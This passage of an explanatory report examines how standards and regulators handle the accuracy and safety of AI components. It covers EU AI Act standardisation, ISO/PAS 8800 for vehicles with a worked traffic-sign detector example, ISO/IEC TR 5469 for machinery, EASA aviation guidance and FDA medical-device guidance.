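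There are strong arguments against one threshold for all AI systems, but they apply much less to a minimum for one narrow use. For example, a standard for melanoma software that supports family doctors could require a minimum recall and specificity on a shared set of images from several hospitals, with separate results for different skin types. The benchmarks that the Commission must encourage could provide such a set. Someone would have to keep the images secret and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their software to the test.

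### The effort to speed up the standards

A committee that set a minimum recall would be deciding how many missed melanomas are acceptable. Even a standard that sets no minimum influences which evidence regulators see. It therefore matters who writes standards and how much opportunity others have to correct them.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the organisations would publish the standard without a formal vote and address comments from the enquiry in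 the next version.

The measures save time, but known mistakes could remain in the first edition. For example, the vision draft swaps the descriptions of false positives and false negatives in its explanation of HOTA, a tracking metric. This does no harm because the formula adds the two numbers together, but a similar mistake elsewhere could change a result. Publication of the vision standard is planned for March 2027, later than the boards' target but before the high-risk requirements apply.

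Before this decision, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, had complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It cited a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice to argue that harmonised standards form part of EU law and should therefore be developed openly. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and improve the balance of interests represented.

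In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission described standardisation as a private activity and said it had no power to interfere in technical content if a standard met the legal requirements. It had earlier told the complainant that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

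CEN-CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation of any European AI standards work, including small companies, academics and civil society groups. This could be true even if large companies have the most influence, since a few members of a diverse committee can do most of the drafting. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim without the experts' affiliations and the minutes.

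Before citing a standard in the Official Journal, the Commission will assess whether it offers a guaranteed level of protection. That will be difficult to assess for an accuracy standard that sets no minimum levels. A provider might follow every step, accept a recall of 60 per cent for melanoma software and still claim a presumption of conformity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that providers remain responsible for meeting the Act itself, so an authority could still object, but it would have to explain why 60 per cent was not appropriate. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

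## Safety standards for vehicles, aircraft, machinery and medical devices

General AI standards do not set pass marks because uses differ so much. Industry documents could be more specific, since a single industry has fewer uses, better-known hazards and often an authority that must approve products before sale. These documents specify the kinds of evidence and argument a company needs, but the company usually still has to work out what error rate is acceptable for its component.

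The 2025 study by the US National Academies describes a gap between machine-learning research and safety engineering. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to raise average performance on shared benchmarks, while safety engineers have to show that dangerous failures are very rare, including in unusual conditions. The study calls for research and training that combine the two approaches.

### Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800

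The car industry had two main safety standards before it wrote one for AI. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers harm from functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of the technology or gaps in the specification. For example, low sun may blind a camera that is working as designed.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses hazardous behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or output insufficiencies. A memory fault that corrupts the pedestrian component's parameters is a hardware error. If the parameters are intact but the network misses people in dark clothing, that is an output insufficiency. The document provides a model for tracing such insufficiencies to their causes, which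 engineers use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce the risk.

One component can fall under more than one document. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that PAS 8800 applies to the trained model and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 applies to conventional software within that system. For the pedestrian component, the code that crops the image would fall under ISO 26262 and the neural network under PAS 8800. Its developers would also need ISO 21448 because the component depends on a camera.

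ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for every use of AI, because the uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It focuses instead on helping each project build its own assurance argument. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

Hazard analysis is also outside the scope of PAS 8800, because engineers do it for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the resulting assumption that someone has already turned the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. It argues that no one has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. Developers of such cars would have to do the hardest calculation before they could use PAS 8800.

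*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares several standards and finds PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. It also concludes that the standards together do not fully cover the limitations of deep neural networks.

### The dataset life cycle

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a reference life cycle for datasets that covers requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with safety analysis of the data at different stages. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that requirements from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can apply to the dataset through the safety requirements on the AI system.

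For example, an analysis of the pedestrian dataset might find no images of wheelchair users at night. The engineers would look for the cause, perhaps that all the collection drives took place in the morning, and ask whether the gap could cause the system to violate a safety requirement. They would then add a dataset requirement for such images and link it to the safety requirement it supports. If the cars later encountered an unexpected type of pedestrian, the engineers would repeat the process.

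A reviewer can use these links to see which data support each safety requirement, but not to confirm that the engineers thought of every condition.

### From requirement to evidence: a traffic-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British Standards Institution, applies the process to a traffic-sign detector. Hawkins, who is also the lead author of AMLAS and a member of the British committee that mirrors the ISO one, presents the example as a single pass through a process that would normally need many.

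The car's safety analysis first determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs the car will meet, the number of video frames its decision software needs and its braking distance. They arrive at three safety requirements:

- The component must detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
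- Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It could mean that false detections may occur in at most 1 per cent of frames, or that no false detection may have a confidence above 99 per cent. On the first reading, a camera that takes 30 frames a second could produce 18 false detections a minute, so the decision software would have to wait for several matching frames before braking.

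Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed signs or the calculation behind the 95 per cent figure, so readers cannot check whether the figure is strict enough. The 5 per cent of missed frames could also be concentrated on certain signs, so that the component misses 1 sign in 20 in every frame.

#### One metric for three requirements

Hawkins combines the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This metric reflects misses, false detections and the positions of the predicted boxes. He adds that developers must justify the claim that meeting the target satisfies the original requirements.

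A detector that finds 90 per cent of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It would meet an average precision target of 0.90 but fail a requirement to detect signs in 95 per cent of frames.

The position requirement has a similar problem, because average precision is calculated from the overlap between boxes in the image. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box. A stop sign looks only about 1.5 per cent smaller at 81.2 metres than at 80 metres, so the boxes for those distances have an intersection over union of 0.97. Even if the evaluator required 0.75, a box that made a sign at 80 metres seem 92 metres away would count as correct, although the error is ten times the permitted 1.2 metres.

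Hawkins calls for evidence that any box that fails the metric also fails the distance requirement. For safety, it matters more that every box with too large a distance error also fails the metric. Testing the three requirements separately would avoid both kinds of mismatch, and developers could still use average precision to compare models.

#### Evidence about the data

The component must also reach the same target across the expected range of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three conditions have three each, which gives 1,728 combinations.

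Five data requirements follow. The table shows the evidence that Hawkins gives for each and a question that a reviewer could still ask.

| Data requirement | Evidence | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Was it in the same position on the vehicle? |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and developers removed signs that the UK does not use | Which British signs are missing? |
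| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the people who draw the boxes, and random checks | How many errors did the checks find? |
| Equal numbers of images for each sign in the UK regulations | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit images | Does the car need to tell the merged signs apart? |
| Images of every viable combination of conditions | Developers found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones | Does every combination appear? |

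The original collection had about 52,000 images and 43 types of sign. Hawkins defines completeness as having the relevant conditions for every class, so covering each combination of conditions once for each type of sign would take 74,304 images. Some combinations may be impossible, and a synthetic image can be easy to make, but a dataset of this size could easily have gaps. Finding enough images of heavy rain would not show whether any of them also have low light and a damaged sign.

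#### Evidence about the model

The developers start with a neural network from an autonomous truck and train many versions for the new task. They keep the versions that meet the performance and robustness targets on internal test data, then choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections and log their reasons.

People who took no part in development create a separate verification dataset. It includes extra images from the extremes of the permitted conditions, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

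Fog is the main concern for this camera, and the developers aim to show that the component detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. They add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and find that the selected model keeps an average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This test helps find the component's limits, but it does not support the comparison with a driver, because Hawkins does not report how well drivers perform or convert the haze level into metres of visibility.

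If a component meets its requirements in only some of its intended conditions, PAS 8800 requires its developers to tell the engineers responsible for the wider system. Hawkins suggests that the engineers could then allow driving only up to a certain level of fog. That would work only if the car could measure fog on the road, so the engineers would also need to relate the artificial haze to real visibility.

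### A battery monitor in Sweden

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the network underestimates the charge, the battery could overcharge and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

Their design adds a conventional monitor that can block the estimate when the voltage and temperature indicate danger. As in Morikawa and Matsubara's monitor design, this moves the strictest safety requirements from the network to the monitor, but only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure.

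Skoglund and colleagues tested the network's robustness by fixing individual bits of the sensor values at 0 or 1, as a hardware fault might. They compared the network's estimates from the altered data with its estimates from the original data.

Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by faults in the current data and then the temperature data. But forcing bits to 0 changed the temperature data the most, so engineers could not have predicted which sensor mattered most from the input data alone.

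The effects also depended on the state of the battery. One voltage fault had a significant effect only when the charge was below about 44 per cent, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it. Other faults had no effect because the affected bits already had the injected value. The absence of errors in those tests is weak evidence that the network is robust.

Skoglund and colleagues used one network and data collected at 25 °C. They measured how much the network's estimates changed, not how far they were from the true charge. They left the evaluation of the monitor to future work, so their results show why the network needs protection but not how well the monitor protects it.

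### The next road-vehicle standard

ISO lists PAS 8800 as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for the first two parts of a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

A technical report with examples, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, may help in the meantime. DIN, the German standards body, lists its start date as 2 June 2026. All three projects are at an early stage, so PAS 8800 remains the available document.

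### Machinery and general functional safety

Outside the car industry, engineers often use IEC 61508 or one of the standards based on it. When ISO and IEC wrote their technical report TR 5469, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is a national edition of that report with the same text.

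TR 5469 classifies AI by how well developers can assure its safety:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and no adequate additional methods are known.

A separate scale describes what the AI does. The examples in the table apply it to a machine with a rotating blade.

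| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | makes automated decisions within a safety-related system | stops the blade when a camera detects a hand |
| A2 | supports a safety-related system without making automated decisions | diagnoses wear in the safety switch |
| B1 | helps to develop a safety-related system that can make automated decisions | generates code for the hand detector |
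| B2 | helps to develop one that makes no automated decisions | generates code for the wear diagnosis |
| C | has no safety function but can affect one indirectly | controls the supply of material, which affects how often people reach towards the blade |
| D | cannot affect a safety function, because engineers have isolated it | counts finished products on a separate computer |

The report offers no suitable methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C. For Class II, it leaves developers to establish an "appropriate set of requirements" for each use. Levels A1 to C apply only to models that do not learn during operation, so the installed model stays the same as the tested one.

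Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may belong to Class I, while the network itself probably belongs to Class II or III. For a hand detector, the boundary between Classes II and III matters most, but it depends on a judgement about whether the additional methods are sufficient. A company selling the detector has a reason to choose Class II, so an independent assessor should review that decision.

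#### Data and tests linked to hazards

TR 5469 treats accuracy as useful for managing training but generally insufficient to establish safety. It recommends deriving the contents of the training and test data from the hazard analysis, and checking them against four criteria. For the hand detector, engineers would ask:

1. Do the data include every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, such as a hand approaching the moving blade?
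2. Do the test data cover the reasonable variations of that scenario, such as bare hands, gloves and long sleeves?
3. Are there enough varied examples of each dangerous situation?
4. Do the results stay the same when small details change, such as the brightness of the image?

The amount of test data should reflect the intended reduction in risk, but the report gives no universal sample size. It suggests combinatorial testing to find missing variations, and simulation where real data are insufficient.

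Correcting one weakness in a learned component can create another. If the detector misses gloved hands, its developers may retrain it with more images of gloves, but the new version could be worse at finding bare hands. According to the report, developers cannot isolate the effect of the added data as they can with many conventional safety measures. They therefore need to repeat the tests for all the hazards, not just the one they tried to fix.

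The Bureau of Indian Standards edition advises collecting performance data during operation and intervening if the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold. It also recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design, because the operating environment may drift from the training data.

Engineers could also redesign the machine so that its safety does not depend on the AI. A conventional light curtain could stop the blade whenever anything crosses the curtain, while the learned component would only adjust the machine's speed. The component could then move from level A1 to level C, because the blade would stop even if the component missed a hand. However, a light curtain cannot distinguish a hand from a piece of material, so the machine might stop more often.

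#### Status and legal force

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. According to DIN's project entry *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools used to develop safety functions. Companies are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards.

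ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* is to provide examples. The comment period for its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, with further stages remaining before publication.

Machinery makers also have legal duties that do not depend on these documents. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires third-party assessment of certain safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, but it sets no minimum accuracy for them.

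### Aviation

An aircraft maker needs approval from an aviation authority, which can refuse a design if the evidence is inadequate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. The guidance is not binding, but it shows applicants what evidence EASA is likely to expect.

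EASA starts with the operational design domain. For a component that finds a runway in camera images, this domain might include the distance to the runway, the approach angle, the height of the sun and the type of runway. Applicants then have to show that their data are complete and representative for this domain.

EASA also wants applicants to quantify how well a model generalises from its data to new inputs. One simple bound applies to a model tested on *n* independent samples that played no part in its development. With confidence 1 − δ,

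true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

The pedestrian component made errors on 1.45 per cent of 10,000 images. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound adds 1.22 percentage points, so the true error is at most 2.67 per cent. Reducing this margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. For the original test, a binomial confidence interval gives a tighter limit of about 1.7 per cent.

Both limits, like the confidence intervals described earlier, are valid only if operating conditions resemble test conditions, so applicants also need evidence that their data represent the operational design domain.

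For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. EASA's machine-learning guidance does not convert this limit into a minimum recall for a runway detector, so applicants have to derive one.

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it.

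In 2025, the industry organisations EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States were still preparing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its initial scope is supervised learning with models trained before use, which excludes components that keep learning in flight. A process standard describes the development activities and records an applicant needs, rather than setting one accuracy level for every aircraft component. If authorities recognise the standard, applicants could use it to show that they meet certification requirements.

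### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many AI-based medical devices before companies can sell them. Its guidance documents contain recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach as long as it meets the underlying law.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI-based device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, test on data that represent the intended patients, and report uncertainty as well as performance. It also recommends reporting results separately for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages or sexes, and for different equipment or clinical sites where these could affect performance.

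Requiring a device to pass separately in each subgroup makes a good device more likely to fail. If it has a 95 per cent chance of passing in each of ten subgroups, and the results are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten. Manufacturers therefore need enough patients in each group, and they should choose the groups and acceptance criteria before seeing the results.

The FDA does not set one accuracy threshold for all AI devices. Many devices reach the market through a comparison with a similar device already on sale. This gives reviewers a more specific reference point than a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, but it may not be very demanding if the older device performs poorly.

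#### Planned changes and monitoring

Manufacturers may want to retrain a device after it goes on sale, for example to support a new scanner. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve plans for such changes in advance. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts of a predetermined change control plan:

1. A description of the planned modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change.
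2. A modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
3. An impact assessment considers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls the risks.

For the new scanner, the protocol might require at least 90 per cent recall on scans from several hospitals, with no significant loss on the older scanners. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release a new version without another submission, provided that the version follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria.

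This removes repeated regulatory reviews, but manufacturers still need new evidence, so a sound protocol also has to limit how often they reuse the same test data.

The draft life-cycle guidance also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. This is worthwhile because performance can vary between health systems even after local tuning, as it did in the Epic sepsis results. The manufacturer also has to decide in advance how large a decline in performance should lead to a warning, a correction or withdrawal of the device.

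### Comparing the four industries

The standards differ more in legal force than in technical advice. Aircraft makers and many medical-device companies need an authority to accept their evidence. PAS 8800 and TR 5469 give carmakers and machinery makers similar advice, but neither document obliges them to follow it.

| | Road vehicles | Machinery | Aviation | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
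| Main documents | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469, with TS 22440 in preparation | EASA guidance, with ED-324/ARP6983 as a joint industry project | FDA guidance |
| Legal force | voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | informative, alongside binding machinery law | non-binding guidance, but aircraft need approval | recommendations, but many devices need authorisation |
| Metric choice | developers choose metrics that support the safety requirements | developers choose metrics and check what each one hides | applicants justify metrics to the authority | manufacturers choose metrics suited to the device and report uncertainty |
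| Numerical targets | developers derive them from the vehicle's safety analysis | no general accuracy target; integrity levels apply to whole safety functions | limits for whole systems, but no general limit for a learned component | no general threshold; often a comparison with an existing device |
| Data coverage | dataset requirements linked to safety requirements | scenarios and variations from the hazard analysis | complete and representative data for the operational design domain | intended patients, relevant subgroups, equipment and sites |
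| Monitoring | field data and periodic review of the assurance argument | field performance, drift and planned updates | operational data for continuing safety assessment | performance monitoring and, where authorised, a plan for changes |
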